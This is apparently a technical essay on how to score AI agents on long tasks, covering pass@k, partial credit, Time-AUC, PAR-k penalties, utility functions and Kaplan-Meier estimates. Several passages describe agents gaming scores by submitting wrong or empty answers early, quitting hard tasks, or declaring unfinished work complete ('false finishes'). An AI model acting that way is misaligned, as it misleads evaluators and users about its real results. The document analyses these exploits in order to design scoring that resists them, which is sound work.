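A pass@k score gives the agent k times the budget of a single run, so it should be compared with results that used the same total budget. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of its 12-minute tries. Five independent tries take at most an hour and have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. A single one-hour run is a better use of the hour only if it succeeds more than 67% of the time. Comparing the 67% with the 20% for one 12-minute run would only show that five tries are more likely to produce a success than one.

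Cost can also change which agent looks better. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 research and optimisation tasks, with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the best of three runs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772. But an Opus run cost about $90 on average and a GPT-5.5 run about $16.50. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost about $50 in total, and the best of them scored higher than the 0.739 that a single Opus run averaged. GPT-5.5 was better value for anyone able to pick the best of three runs, which is realistic here because these tasks let the agent measure its results as it works.

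The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on the average of three runs but only 0.122 on the best of three, so the weaker models could often produce good work but did so less consistently. On the four GPU programming tasks, Opus 4.7 had the highest average score and GPT-5.5 had the highest best-of-three score.

### How partial credit works

Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for work that meets some of a task's requirements. The usual method is to split the task into subtasks, grade each one from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average:

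R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here r is the grade for a subtask and w is its weight. Suppose an agent building an online shop finishes the catalogue, search box and basket but not the checkout, so the shop can't sell anything. The agent still scores 0.75 with equal weights, or 0.5 if the checkout counts three times as much as each of the other parts.

A scorer can turn R back into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold, such as 0.95. The choice of threshold can also change how agents rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a run as a pass at 0.75 or above and ranks agents by the share of tasks they pass in all three runs. It repeated the ranking at six other thresholds and compared each result with the original using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. The correlation was 0.89 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.93 at 0.80. It fell to 0.74 at 0.90, where roughly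 one pair of agents in eight had switched order.

Suppose that, in the three-agent example, A's four timeouts each earn 0.5 for half-finished work, B's two timeouts each earn 0.1 for almost no work, and C's three wrong submissions each earn 0.9 for being nearly right.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks only | 60% | 80% | 70% | B, C, A |
| Pass at 0.9 or above | 60% | 80% | 100% | C, B, A |
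| Average partial credit | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.97 | C, B, A |

C now leads comfortably, and the average has no way of showing that it declared three faulty results finished.

### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Li and colleagues designed Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench to give partial credit. Its 46 tasks fall into nine categories, which include reproducing experiments from research papers, repairing a climate-data pipeline, advising on a company buyout and playing Super Mario through a terminal. Nearly all the models ran in the same harness, Terminus 2, under the 90-minute limit.

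When a run ends, a grading program inside the container scores the subtasks. It grades some as yes or no, such as whether a service responds, and others on a sliding scale, such as how close a reproduced measurement comes to the original. For games and repeated audits, the score is based on the share of rounds or levels the agent completes. The agent can see a few simple checks, but these carry little weight. On the repair tasks, most of the credit comes from hidden cases with changes such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images, so an agent can't earn much credit by patching the visible examples.

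The first results, from July 2026, covered 15 models. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 15.2% of tasks at a threshold of 0.95 and 10.9% at 1.0. The averages across models were 4.3% and 1.7%, and ten of the 15 models passed no tasks at 1.0. A later version covers 17 models, and 50 of its 782 runs (6.4%) pass at the 0.95 threshold. Grok 4.5 passed 13 tasks at that threshold, giving it the highest pass rate, 28%.

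Partial credit is most useful at this level of difficulty. Among the first 15 models, four had solved one task at the 0.95 threshold and five had solved two, so one lucky run could move a model ahead of several others. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 had both solved none, but their average rewards were 0.25 and 0.08. Kimi K2.6 also came close to passing five times, once with a score of 0.94, so it would have had at least one pass at a threshold of 0.9. Across all 17 models, there were 50 passes and 90 near-misses (runs that scored at least 0.75 but less than 0.95).

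Smaller differences are less reliable. The four models that each solved one task had average rewards between 0.27 and 0.32, and with one run per task, a gap of 0.05 could easily be luck.

The rank correlation between pass rate and average reward is 0.74 in the 17-model version, so the two measures broadly agree but rank many models differently. The correlation was 0.56 with 15 models, before two models were added, so it is only a rough guide. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a suite of 20 programming tasks, found less disagreement. Its agents passed 5% to 16.7% of tasks and earned 25% to 51% of the credit for individual steps. Ranking by step credit separated some tied agents and swapped only one neighbouring pair, whose step scores were 41.8 and 42.0.

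Two numbers in the 17-model version look wrong. One is the total of 660 unresolved runs, of which the 518 timeouts make up 79%. The 17 models made 782 runs and passed 50, which leaves 732 unresolved. The 660 matches the earlier version, in which 15 models made 690 runs and passed 30, so the breakdown by cause was evidently carried over without the two new models. If the older runs still stand, timeouts make up between 71% and 81% of unresolved runs for all 17 models, depending on how the 72 missing runs ended, and so remain the main cause of failure.

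The other oddity is Hy3, a Tencent model, which averages 176.1 minutes per task despite a 90-minute limit. In the earlier version it averaged 91.3. Time spent starting or closing a run could explain why a few other models averaged a minute or two over 90, but it can't explain Hy3's extra 86 minutes. Perhaps Hy3 had a longer limit in newer runs, or the clock included long waits. Until the cause is known, Hy3's result shouldn't be ranked against the others.

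Li and colleagues set the difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks repeatedly and adjusting them until they were challenging but still solvable in principle. The ranking also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have placed a few positions lower because its own failures helped shape the tasks.

#### False finishes

In the 15-model results, the agent stopped on its own before the limit in 124 of the 660 unresolved runs. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes", in which the agent had scored at least 0.75 and apparently judged the work complete, but the hidden checks still found faults. Kimi K2.7 Code, for instance, stopped at 0.92 on a task to speed up a database.

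Li and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is and check it too little. That may well be true, but half of the 14 cases come from a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four legal matters with about 600 documents. Seven models stopped work on it with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since all seven made the same mistake, the task may have requirements that its instructions don't make clear. Auditing the task would show how well the cases support the conclusion.

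### Which version of the work to grade

To give partial credit, evaluators must decide what to grade when time runs out. The simplest option is to grade whatever is in the container at that moment. This can be harsh on an agent that the harness stops mid-edit, because a program that would have scored 0.8 a minute earlier may no longer start.

The alternative is to grade the best version the agent had at any point. *Beyond Final Scores* compared this with grading the final work for seven models and found that, depending on the model, the final work scored between 80% and 99% of the highest score reached during the run. The choice hardly matters for most of the models, but one had lost a fifth of its best score by the end.

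Grading the final state is usually right, because that is what the user receives. Grading the best version assumes somebody would have known which version was best, which in practice requires a check that the user can also run.

### Averaging the score over time

A final score takes no account of when the agent earned it. One remedy is to grade the work throughout the run and take the average over the whole period. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, call this *Time-AUC*, for the area under the curve of score against time. If q(t) is the score of the work at time t, and the measured period runs from t₀ to the limit B, then:

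Time-AUC = (1 / (B − t₀)) × ∫ q(t) dt, taken from t₀ to B

If the agent stops early, its last score carries forward to the end. In a one-hour run, an agent that scores 0 until it reaches 0.8 at ten minutes and then stops gets 0.67. If it reaches 0.8 at fifty minutes instead, it gets 0.13.

In the three-agent example with full marks only, each task counts as 0 until the agent solves it and 1 afterwards. A solves six tasks at minute 10 and so has six successes for 50 of the 60 minutes, which gives an average score of 0.6 × 50/60 = 0.50. The scorer could also average over a longer period, because the user keeps the finished work after the run ends.

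| Period averaged | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | A |
| 120 minutes | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | C |
| 240 minutes | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 | B |

Each agent can come first on the same runs, depending on the length of the period. A scorer who reports Time-AUC should therefore explain the choice of period, since it sets how much speed counts, and publish the final scores alongside the Time-AUC.

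Wu and colleagues used Time-AUC to test BeliefWeaver, a program that helps an agent recover from its mistakes. On 23 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0, the full system had the best final score, 46.6, compared with 45.5 and 41.6 for two simpler versions and 36.5 for the unmodified agent. On Time-AUC, the full system scored 36.3 and came third, behind the simpler versions at 37.4 and 36.7. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so neither ranking is reliable.

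Run time also needs a definition. Wu and colleagues count only the time the agent spends carrying out the work. They leave out the time BeliefWeaver takes to choose what to try next, although a user would have to wait for that too. The full system made about 33 requests per task for these choices, while the simpler versions made fewer than ten.

### Whether unfinished work is worth anything

A partial score is useful to a developer even if the work is discarded, because it shows whether a new model gets further than the old one on tasks that neither can finish. Wang and colleagues use partial scores in training for a similar reason. Giving every timed-out run a zero would hide the difference between an agent that had nearly finished and one that had barely started.

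Whether partial work is useful to a user depends on the kind of task. The tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* start from a working but deliberately poor program, and the score measures how far the agent has improved it towards an expert's version. An agent that gets halfway still leaves a better program than it started with, so half marks are fair.

Many tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench don't have this property. In one, the agent plays chess against an engine far stronger than any human and is scored by how long it lasts before checkmate. Lasting longer is a reasonable sign of skill, but the agent still loses. In the audit tasks, a report with mostly correct figures may be worse than no report if the reader can't tell which figures are wrong.

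Partial credit can also come mainly from easier tasks. Li and colleagues call a task easy if the models' average reward on it was at least 0.5, and eight tasks met that threshold. All four near-misses they name for Kimi K2.6 were on those eight tasks. These near-misses show that Kimi could do most of the work on tasks where other models also did well, but they offer little evidence about the other 38 tasks.

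The most direct way to measure the value of unfinished work is to have someone finish it. Wu and colleagues did a version of this by stopping an agent partway through a task, saving the container's state and having several methods continue from there. On 25 tasks from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the unmodified agent ended with an average score of 12.3 out of 100. Its average over the whole continuation period was also 12.3, which suggests that it made almost no progress after the restart. BeliefWeaver, another of the methods, reached 14.8, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

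This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hand half-finished work to another agent, but the test allowed only 12 minutes per task in total, compared with 90 in the original suite. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare these continuations with agents starting from scratch, so we can't tell whether the earlier work saved any time.

Neither they nor Li and colleagues measured how long a person would need to finish what an agent had left. A fairly simple experiment could give some programmers the agent's files and others an empty folder, then compare how long they take to reach a passing solution. If a task takes an hour from scratch and 50 minutes from the agent's files, the agent saved a sixth of the time, even if the grader gave it 0.8. If untangling and finishing the agent's files takes 70 minutes, the agent's work added 10 minutes. Without such measurements, the pass rate is the better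 headline figure for anyone choosing an agent, and average partial credit belongs in a separate column.

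## Adding a time penalty for unfinished runs

A penalised average combines speed and failure in one number by counting every failed run as a large fixed time. The success rate does not measure speed, and the mean time on solved tasks leaves out failed runs.

### How PAR-k works

*PAR-k*, short for penalised average runtime, is the mean time per run when the scorer enters the actual time for each success and k times the limit for each failure. If s is the total time of the successful runs divided by the number of all runs, f is the failure rate and L is the limit, then:

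PAR-k = s + k × L × f

Lower scores are better. The solved time per run, s, is the total time of successful runs divided by the number of all runs, whereas the mean time on solved tasks divides by successes only. In the three-agent example, A's six successes took 60 minutes in total, so its mean time on solved tasks is ten minutes, but its s is six minutes because it had ten runs.

If every failure counts in full, including C's wrong submissions, A scores 6 + 24k minutes, B scores 36 + 12k and C scores 14 + 18k.

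| Penalty | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 30 | 48 | 32 | A, C, B |
| k = 2 | 54 | 60 | 50 | C, A, B |
| k = 10 | 246 | 156 | 194 | B, C, A |

Each agent comes first under one of these penalties, and all three penalties are in common use.

When only full marks count, Time-AUC (the average score over time) is PAR-k on another scale. Over a period of k × L, where L is the time limit, it equals 1 − PAR-k / (k × L). For A over 120 minutes, that is 1 − 54/120 = 0.55, the same figure as in the previous section. Choosing the averaging period is therefore the same as choosing k.

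### Where the penalty came from

Programs that solve hard search problems often have dozens of settings, and the right combination can make them many times faster. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2009) describes a tool that searches for good combinations automatically. One program it was used to tune, the commercial optimiser CPLEX, had 63 settings and about 10³⁷ combinations. The tool tries a combination on a set of sample problems, stops any run that reaches a cutoff, and needs a single number to compare the new combination with the old one.

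Hutter and colleagues wanted to use the mean runtime, but the mean can't be calculated when some runs never finish. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest runs would have taken. In their early experiments, however, tuning for the median produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though always less than half. Tuning for the mean produced good runtimes overall and competitive medians.

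The three-agent example has the same problem. If failures count as longer than any success, the median times are 10 minutes for A, 45 for B and 20 for C. A's median would stay at 10 whether its four timeouts were a minute from success or nowhere near it. Hutter and colleagues therefore kept the mean and counted each unsuccessful run as taking ten times the cutoff.

With a penalty that large, the score depends mostly on how many runs fail. In one of their tests, the logic solver SAPS had five seconds for each graph-colouring problem, so a failed run counted as 50 seconds. With its original settings, SAPS scored 20.41 seconds, so between 34% and 41% of its runs must have failed. After tuning, it scored 0.32 seconds, which means fewer than 1% failed.

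*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) describes PAR-10 as one of the most common measures in algorithm selection, where software picks a solver for each new problem. According to *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022), the 2021 International SAT Competition used PAR-2 to score programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true.

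PAR scores from different problem sets are hard to compare because they depend on the cutoff and the problems' difficulty. Tornede and colleagues put them on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a perfect chooser and 1 is the score of the best single solver. A team that routes tasks between agents could use the same scale. Suppose the team has only A and B, and B can solve the four tasks that A fails. A perfect router would send six tasks to A and four to B, for an average of 24 minutes and no failures. B, the better single agent, scores 156 on PAR-10. A router that scored 90 would get (90 − 24) / (156 − 24) = 0.5, which means it achieved half of the possible improvement over B.

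### When the penalty changes the order

Two agents tie at the value of k where their PAR-k scores are equal. Setting s₁ + kLf₁ equal to s₂ + kLf₂ and solving for k gives the crossing point:

k* = (difference in solved time per run) / (L × difference in failure rate)

The crossing point for A and C is (14 − 6) / (60 × 0.1) = 1.33. For A and B it is 30 / 12 = 2.5, and for B and C it is 22 / 6 = 3.67. Above each crossing point, the agent of the pair that fails less often is ahead.

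| Range of k | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.33 | A, C, B |
| 1.33 to 2.5 | C, A, B |
| 2.5 to 3.67 | C, B, A |
| Above 3.67 | B, C, A |

If one agent has both the lower solved time per run and the lower failure rate, no penalty can change which one ranks first. That agent leads at k = 0, and every increase in k adds more to the other agent's score. The formula then gives a negative k*, which no scorer would use.

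That condition is stricter than necessary. An agent that solves more tasks usually spends more time solving them, so its solved time per run is often higher even when it is plainly better. Comparing PAR-1 and the failure rate is more useful. Going from PAR-1 to PAR-k adds (k − 1) × L × f to a score, so an agent that leads on PAR-1 and fails less often also leads at every higher k.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, published scores at three penalties to check whether the choice of penalty affected their result. They compared their own method, CL, with two other programs. All three learn a model of a timed system by querying it, and none is an AI agent. Each program had 300 seconds for each of 240 test systems.

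| Program | Solved | PAR-1 (seconds) | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 196.0 | 384.8 | 1,894.8 |
| TCT | 175 | 96.4 | 177.7 | 827.7 |
| CL | 213 | 54.4 | 88.2 | 358.2 |

The order is the same in every column. CL leads on PAR-1 and solves the most systems, so no penalty of 1 or more could move it from first place. Its solved time per run is the highest of the three, at 20.7 seconds against 15.2 for TCT and 7.3 for TOT, so it isn't strictly better on both counts. All three crossing points are at a penalty of about 0.1.

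Chen and colleagues conclude that their comparison is robust to the penalty. This holds for the totals but not for every part of the test. They divided the 240 systems into eight groups of 30. In the sixth group, TCT solved all 30 with a PAR-1 of 21.6 seconds, while CL solved 29 with a PAR-1 of 19.6. CL's single timeout adds ten seconds to its average each time k goes up by one, so TCT has the better score once k exceeds 1.2. At k = 2, CL would score 29.6 seconds and TCT would still score 21.6.

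Speed also can't make up for a gap in success rate of more than 1/k, because an agent's solved time per run can't exceed the time limit. The largest gap speed can offset is 50 percentage points for PAR-2 and 10 for PAR-10. On a ten-task suite with one run each, any difference in success rate is at least 10 points, so PAR-10 in effect ranks agents by tasks solved and uses time to break ties. On a suite of several hundred tasks, two agents may be only two or three points apart, so speed can still decide their order under PAR-10.

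PAR-k scores also depend on the time limit, and raising it can move them in either direction. Graham and colleagues point out that a program's score can fall when the limit rises, because fewer runs incur the penalty. B fails every task under a 40-minute limit, so its PAR-10 is 400 minutes, but under a 60-minute limit it is 156. A's PAR-10 rises from 54 minutes under a 12-minute limit to 246 under a 60-minute one, although A solves the same six tasks in ten minutes each under both limits. Comparing PAR-10 scores from suites with different limits is therefore close to meaningless.

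### Fast wrong answers

In the scores above, C's wrong submissions receive the full penalty, although each took only 15 minutes. Researchers who compare solvers rarely face this problem. Graham and colleagues assume that a program either returns a correct answer or runs forever, and some versions of the PAR formula make a similar assumption. Tornede and colleagues apply the penalty when the runtime exceeds the cutoff, and Chen and colleagues add up solved runs and timed-out runs, with no third category. Hutter and colleagues word the rule more broadly and apply the penalty to every unsuccessful run.

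Using the timeout-only version for AI agents would let them avoid the penalty by submitting wrong answers. Each of C's wrong submissions would count as 15 minutes, giving C an average of (7 × 20 + 3 × 15) / 10 = 18.5 minutes. C never times out, so its average doesn't depend on k. For any k of 1 or more, A scores at least 30 minutes and B at least 48, so C would always come first, and raising k would only widen its lead.

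C at least solves seven tasks, but an agent that submitted an empty file after one minute on every task would average one minute and beat all three.

An agent that knows its time limit could exploit the same gap less blatantly. If it is stuck at minute 59, it can submit whatever it has and be scored at 59 minutes instead of 60k. Tuning an agent to this score would therefore train it to present unfinished work as finished. To prevent this, a PAR-k ranking should penalize wrong submissions and runs in which the agent gave up at least as heavily as timeouts. A later section discusses whether a false claim of success should be penalized more.

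### What a failure costs the user

A penalty of 2 or 10 is only a convention. If scorers know what users do after a failure, they can base the penalty on that instead.

#### Trying again

If the user reruns the agent until it succeeds, and the runs are independent, the expected time to a success is the total time of all runs divided by the number of successes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time of ten runs (minutes) | 300 | 480 | 185 |
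| Successes | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Expected time to a success (minutes) | 50 | 60 | 26.4 |

A fails four times for every six times it succeeds, so the user waits through an average of two-thirds of a failed run before each success. That wait averages 40 minutes, and the successful run takes another ten.

Any k between 1.33 and 2.5 puts the agents in the same order, but no single k reproduces these times, because the time a failure adds depends on the agent the user goes back to. After a timeout, A's user has lost 60 minutes and faces another 50, so k = 1.83. B's user has lost 60 and faces another 60, so k = 2. C's user loses 15 minutes to each failure and faces another 26.4, which together are less than the 60-minute limit.

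C's lead depends on the user noticing its wrong submissions. If checking a submission takes v minutes, C's user needs ten checks for every seven successes, while A's user needs one check per success. C takes 26.4 + 1.43v minutes per success and A takes 50 + v, so C is faster until a check takes 55 minutes. A check takes almost no time with an automatic test suite, but checking a legal brief or an audit report could quite plausibly take 55 minutes.

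The independence assumption is the weaker one. If A's four timeouts were on tasks it can never solve, A would keep retrying them forever. Checking this requires running each task several times.

#### Handing the task to a person

Many users would give up on the agent after one failure and have a person do the task. If the person needs H minutes, a timeout costs L + H minutes in total, which gives a penalty of:

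k = 1 + H / L

If the time limit is 60 minutes and a person needs three hours to do the task, k = 4. The expected time per task is 102 minutes for A and 84 for B. C's failures end after 15 minutes, so a person can start sooner, and its expected time is 14 + 0.3 × (15 + 180) = 72.5 minutes. If the scorer counted C's failures as full 60-minute runs, C's expected time would be 86 minutes, which is worse than B's. B would also rank first if C's users typically needed more than about 38 minutes to discover that a submission was wrong.

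Under this formula, PAR-1 corresponds to a person doing the task instantly after the agent fails, PAR-2 to a person needing as long as the agent's time limit, and PAR-10 with a 60-minute limit to nine hours of human work. SWE-Marathon's language server task has a three-hour limit and requires at least 40 hours of expert work, so k would be at least 14.

The same calculation shows whether to use an agent at all. Trying A first takes 30 + 0.4H minutes on average, while a person working alone takes H, so A saves time only if H is more than 50 minutes. The break-even point is 60 minutes for B and 26.4 for C. These are the retry times in the table above, so an agent is worth trying when its expected time to a success is shorter than the time a person would need.

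These calculations treat a minute of an agent's time as equal to a minute of a person's. If the agent costs $6 an hour and the person $60, the average cost per task with H = 180 is about $75 for A, $41 for B and $56 for C. C gets the work done soonest, but B is cheapest because it leaves the fewest tasks to the person. The scorer has to decide whether users care about time or cost before computing any penalty.

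#### Reviewing and redoing

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to office work in *GDPval*. GDPval is OpenAI's suite of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. In one routine they analyse, an expert asks a model for the work and reviews it. If the result is unsatisfactory, the expert asks again, and does the task alone if the model still hasn't succeeded after a set number of attempts. They found that this routine could save time and money compared with an unaided expert. The cost results cover only OpenAI's own models because OpenAI could not get estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

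This routine adds a review after every attempt, including the successful ones. If an attempt takes M minutes, a review takes V minutes and the work is satisfactory with probability p, then one attempt, with a person taking over if the work is unsatisfactory, takes M + V + (1 − p) × H minutes on average.

A rough example shows how much review time matters. In GDPval, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be at least as good as the human expert's, and they took over an hour on average per comparison. Suppose the model takes 15 minutes to attempt a task, a review takes 60, and a person, who does the task if the attempt fails, takes 420. The expected time with one attempt is 75 + 0.524 × 420 = 295 minutes, about 30% less than doing the task by hand. Allowing a second attempt lowers the expected time to 230 minutes. Trying the model saves time only on tasks that would take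 a person more than 75 / 0.476 = 158 minutes, and reviewing accounts for four-fifths of that threshold.

The estimate for two attempts is probably too optimistic. A model that misunderstood the instructions once is likely to misunderstand them again, so its chance of success on the second attempt is probably below 47.6%. An expert reviewing the work may also miss a fault, and the formula doesn't account for that.

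#### Charging runs in dollars

Terminal-Bench, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE rank agents by success rate or average score, with no time penalty for failure. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to penalizing failure this way, but it works in dollars and energy. It tests five models on 220 GDPval tasks and values each task at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. A run is credited with that value if its output matches or beats the expert's, and with nothing otherwise. The paper charges every run for its computing, including runs that fail or time out.

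The model GLM 5.2 produced work worth $74.19 per task on average, or $72.27 after computing costs. Computing cost less than 3% of the value, so ranking by net value is almost the same as ranking by the value of the tasks solved. The main loss from a failed run is the work that somebody still has to do, since the run itself costs little.

Dividing net value by energy changes which model ranks first. Gemma 4 31B delivered 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy, so it produced about 2.5 times as much value per joule. Value per joule is a useful measure for a company with a fixed power supply and more tasks than it can run. A company with a fixed list of tasks would lose almost half the value by switching from GLM to Gemma. The dollar figures depend on an AI judge's verdicts, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

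Their measure of expert time saved is more lenient towards failures. A success saves the expert's time minus the agent's, and a failure counts as zero, even if somebody waited an hour for it. Applied to the three-agent example with H = 180, this measure would credit A with saving 102 minutes per task. Subtracting the 24 minutes per task that A spends on timeouts leaves 78. B would drop from 108 to 96 and C from 112 to 107.5, so the order would not change, but A would look much better than it is. (Anyone who does other work while the agent runs loses less than this.)

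### Utility functions in place of a penalty

Graham and colleagues criticise all capped and penalised averages. They call the penalty factor arbitrary, and they argue that PAR-1 absurdly treats solving a problem as worth nothing. Suppose a user gains v from a solved problem and loses one unit for each minute of computing. A success at minute t is then worth v − t, and a timeout at the limit of L minutes is worth −L. PAR-1 is equivalent to this scoring with v = 0, but a user who gained nothing from a solution would not run the program at all.

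The objection is weaker for higher penalties. By the same algebra, PAR-k corresponds to v = (k − 1) × L. With a 60-minute limit, PAR-2 values a solved task at 60 minutes of computing and PAR-10 values it at 540. Choosing k therefore sets the value of a solved task, and the score matches the human-fallback formula with v in place of H. A scorer who can justify that value can justify the penalty, so the objection applies to scorers who use 10 because other people do.

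They instead derive the score from preferences. They set out six axioms about how a reasonable person chooses between programs with different runtimes. Four resemble the axioms of standard expected-utility theory, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two are specific to runtimes: a guaranteed faster answer is never worse than a guaranteed slower one, and an answer before the cutoff is better than none.

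Graham and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts these axioms must rank programs by the average of a utility function. The function equals 1 for an immediate answer, never rises as time passes, and is 0 at the cutoff. Its value at minute 20, for example, is the probability p that would make the user indifferent between a certain answer after 20 minutes and a gamble that gives an immediate answer with probability p and otherwise runs until the cutoff without one.

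PAR-k is one such function, a straight line that drops to zero at the cutoff. Other shapes follow from what the user knows about the deadline. If the user knows only its average, Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions, which makes utility decay exponentially. If the user knows only its order of magnitude, Graham and colleagues derive a utility that halves each time the runtime doubles. The table shows the three agents' scores under five of these functions, with each wrong submission scored 0.

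| Situation | Utility at minute t | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60-minute deadline, no reward for speed | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | B |
| Deadline equally likely at any time up to 60 minutes | 1 − t/60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | A |
| 60-minute limit, a success worth 60 minutes of computing | 1 − t/120 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | C |
| Average deadline of 60 minutes, no maximum | e^(−t/60) | 0.51 or more | 0.38 or more | 0.50 | A |
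| Deadline of 10 minutes or more, order of magnitude known | 1 up to minute 10, then 10/t | 0.60 or more | 0.18 or more | 0.35 | A |

In the last two rows, an answer after minute 60 still has some value, so the runs that timed out could have raised A's and B's scores if they had continued, but only by a limited amount because a late answer is worth little. In the fourth row, A's score is between 0.51 and 0.66 and B's is between 0.38 and 0.45, whatever the stopped runs would have done. The true mean runtime has no upper bound, because a single stopped run could have continued for any length of time.

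Graham and colleagues use this to show that 666 runs are guaranteed to be enough to estimate a score to within 0.1 with at least 95% confidence, however long the program's slowest runs would take. For the exponential utility in the fourth row, each run would need a time limit of about three hours. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer runs may be enough in practice, but ten are far too few to distinguish A's score of 0.51 from C's 0.50.

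They also tested how much the choice of utility function matters. They took 972 settings of the solver minisat, picked the best one under one utility function, and scored it under another. Some mismatches lost almost no utility, but the worst lost 37% of what was available. When they rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several functions, each produced a different top three.

The theory needs some adaptation for AI agents. It assumes that all solutions are equally good, although an appendix extends it to solutions of varying quality, and it does not account for confident wrong answers. The table scores C's wrong submissions 0, the same as a timeout, but a user who acts on a wrong answer may end up worse off than if the agent had produced nothing.

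Someone scoring an agent for one company can ask about the company's deadlines and choose a utility function to match. A public leaderboard's readers have many different deadlines, so its maintainers can publish the time limit and each agent's solved time per run and failure rate. Readers can then compute PAR-k with whatever k suits their needs. To use the exponential or halving function, they would need the time and outcome of every run.

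## Estimating completion times when runs are cut off

Readers who want to apply their own utility function need to know what share of its tasks an agent had solved by each minute. If every run has the same time limit and none is interrupted, the scorer can find these shares by counting. For example, agent A had solved 60% of its tasks by minute 10, and agent B had solved none until minute 45. Counting doesn't work when a server fails at minute 15 of a run, because that run's solving time is then censored at 15 minutes instead of at the limit.

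*Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with censored times, uses the data from each interrupted run up to the point where it was cut off. In medicine, the event being timed is usually a death. Here it is the solving of a task, so a run "survives" while its task is unsolved, and an agent that solves tasks quickly has low survival. The time measured here is the time the agent takes. The next section covers survival models of human task time.

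### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each moment when a run succeeds, the scorer takes the runs that were still going just before it and works out what share of them did not succeed. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated share of tasks still unsolved at time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

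Here n is the number of runs still going just before a success, d is the number that succeed at that moment, and the product covers every success up to time t.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. It solves the task in three runs, after 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and outages end the other two runs after 15 and 30 minutes.

| Minute | Event | Runs still going just before | Share of them not solved | Estimated share solved so far |
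|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Solved | 5 | 4/5 | 20% |
| 15 | Outage | 4 | no change | 20% |
| 20 | Solved | 3 | 2/3 | 46.7% |
| 30 | Outage | 2 | no change | 46.7% |
| 40 | Solved | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Dropping the two interrupted runs would give a success rate of 66.7% by minute 20, and counting them as failures would give 40%. Dropping both ignores the fact that the run that ended at minute 30 was still unsolved at minute 20. Only the run that ended at minute 15 is in doubt. If it would have succeeded by minute 20, the true rate is 60%, and otherwise it is 40%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes this run had the same chance of success by minute 20 as the three runs that continued past minute 15, one of which succeeded by then. The run therefore counts as a third of a success, which gives 2⅓ successes out of five, or 46.7%.

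The jump to 100% at minute 40 comes from a single run. The data alone show only that the share by then was between 60% and 100%, so a published curve should include the number of runs still going at each point.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate corrects the success rates in the fault example from the section on limits, where each minute carried a 1% chance of an outage and the rates were wrong whether the broken runs were counted or dropped. With enough runs, it gives the true rates of 60% for A and 80% for B, because 60% of the A runs that reach minute 10 succeed at that point, as do 80% of the B runs that reach minute 45. C needs one more step because of its wrong submissions.

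The scorer also has to define when a task counts as solved. Some Terminal-Bench runs time out but still pass, which means the solution appeared at some unknown moment before the limit. The scorer can find that moment by checking saved versions of the files. Otherwise, the scorer has to use the submission time as the solving time and count these runs as unsolved at the limit.

### When interruptions are related to progress

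The estimate is right only if the runs cut off at any minute had the same prospects as the other runs still going at that minute. This assumption can hold even if long runs have more outages than short ones. In the fault example, B's runs broke most often, but its estimate was right because at each minute the fault was equally likely to hit any run still going.

The assumption fails when a run's chance of being hit by an outage depends on how well it is going. Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a 60-minute limit. Five would succeed at minute 30, and the other five are stuck. The stuck runs send so many requests that the provider cuts off four of them at minute 20 for exceeding their quota. Six runs are left at minute 30 and five of them succeed, so the estimate is 83% instead of 50%. If outages had instead hit four of the five good runs before minute 30, perhaps because a large final test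 overloaded the server, the estimate would have been 17%.

Censoring runs that the agent gave up on is worse, because the agent decides which runs end. If it quits all five hard tasks at minute 20 and the scorer records those times as censored, only the five good runs remain and the estimate is 100%. An agent could get a perfect score by quitting every task it found difficult, so giving up counts as a failure here too.

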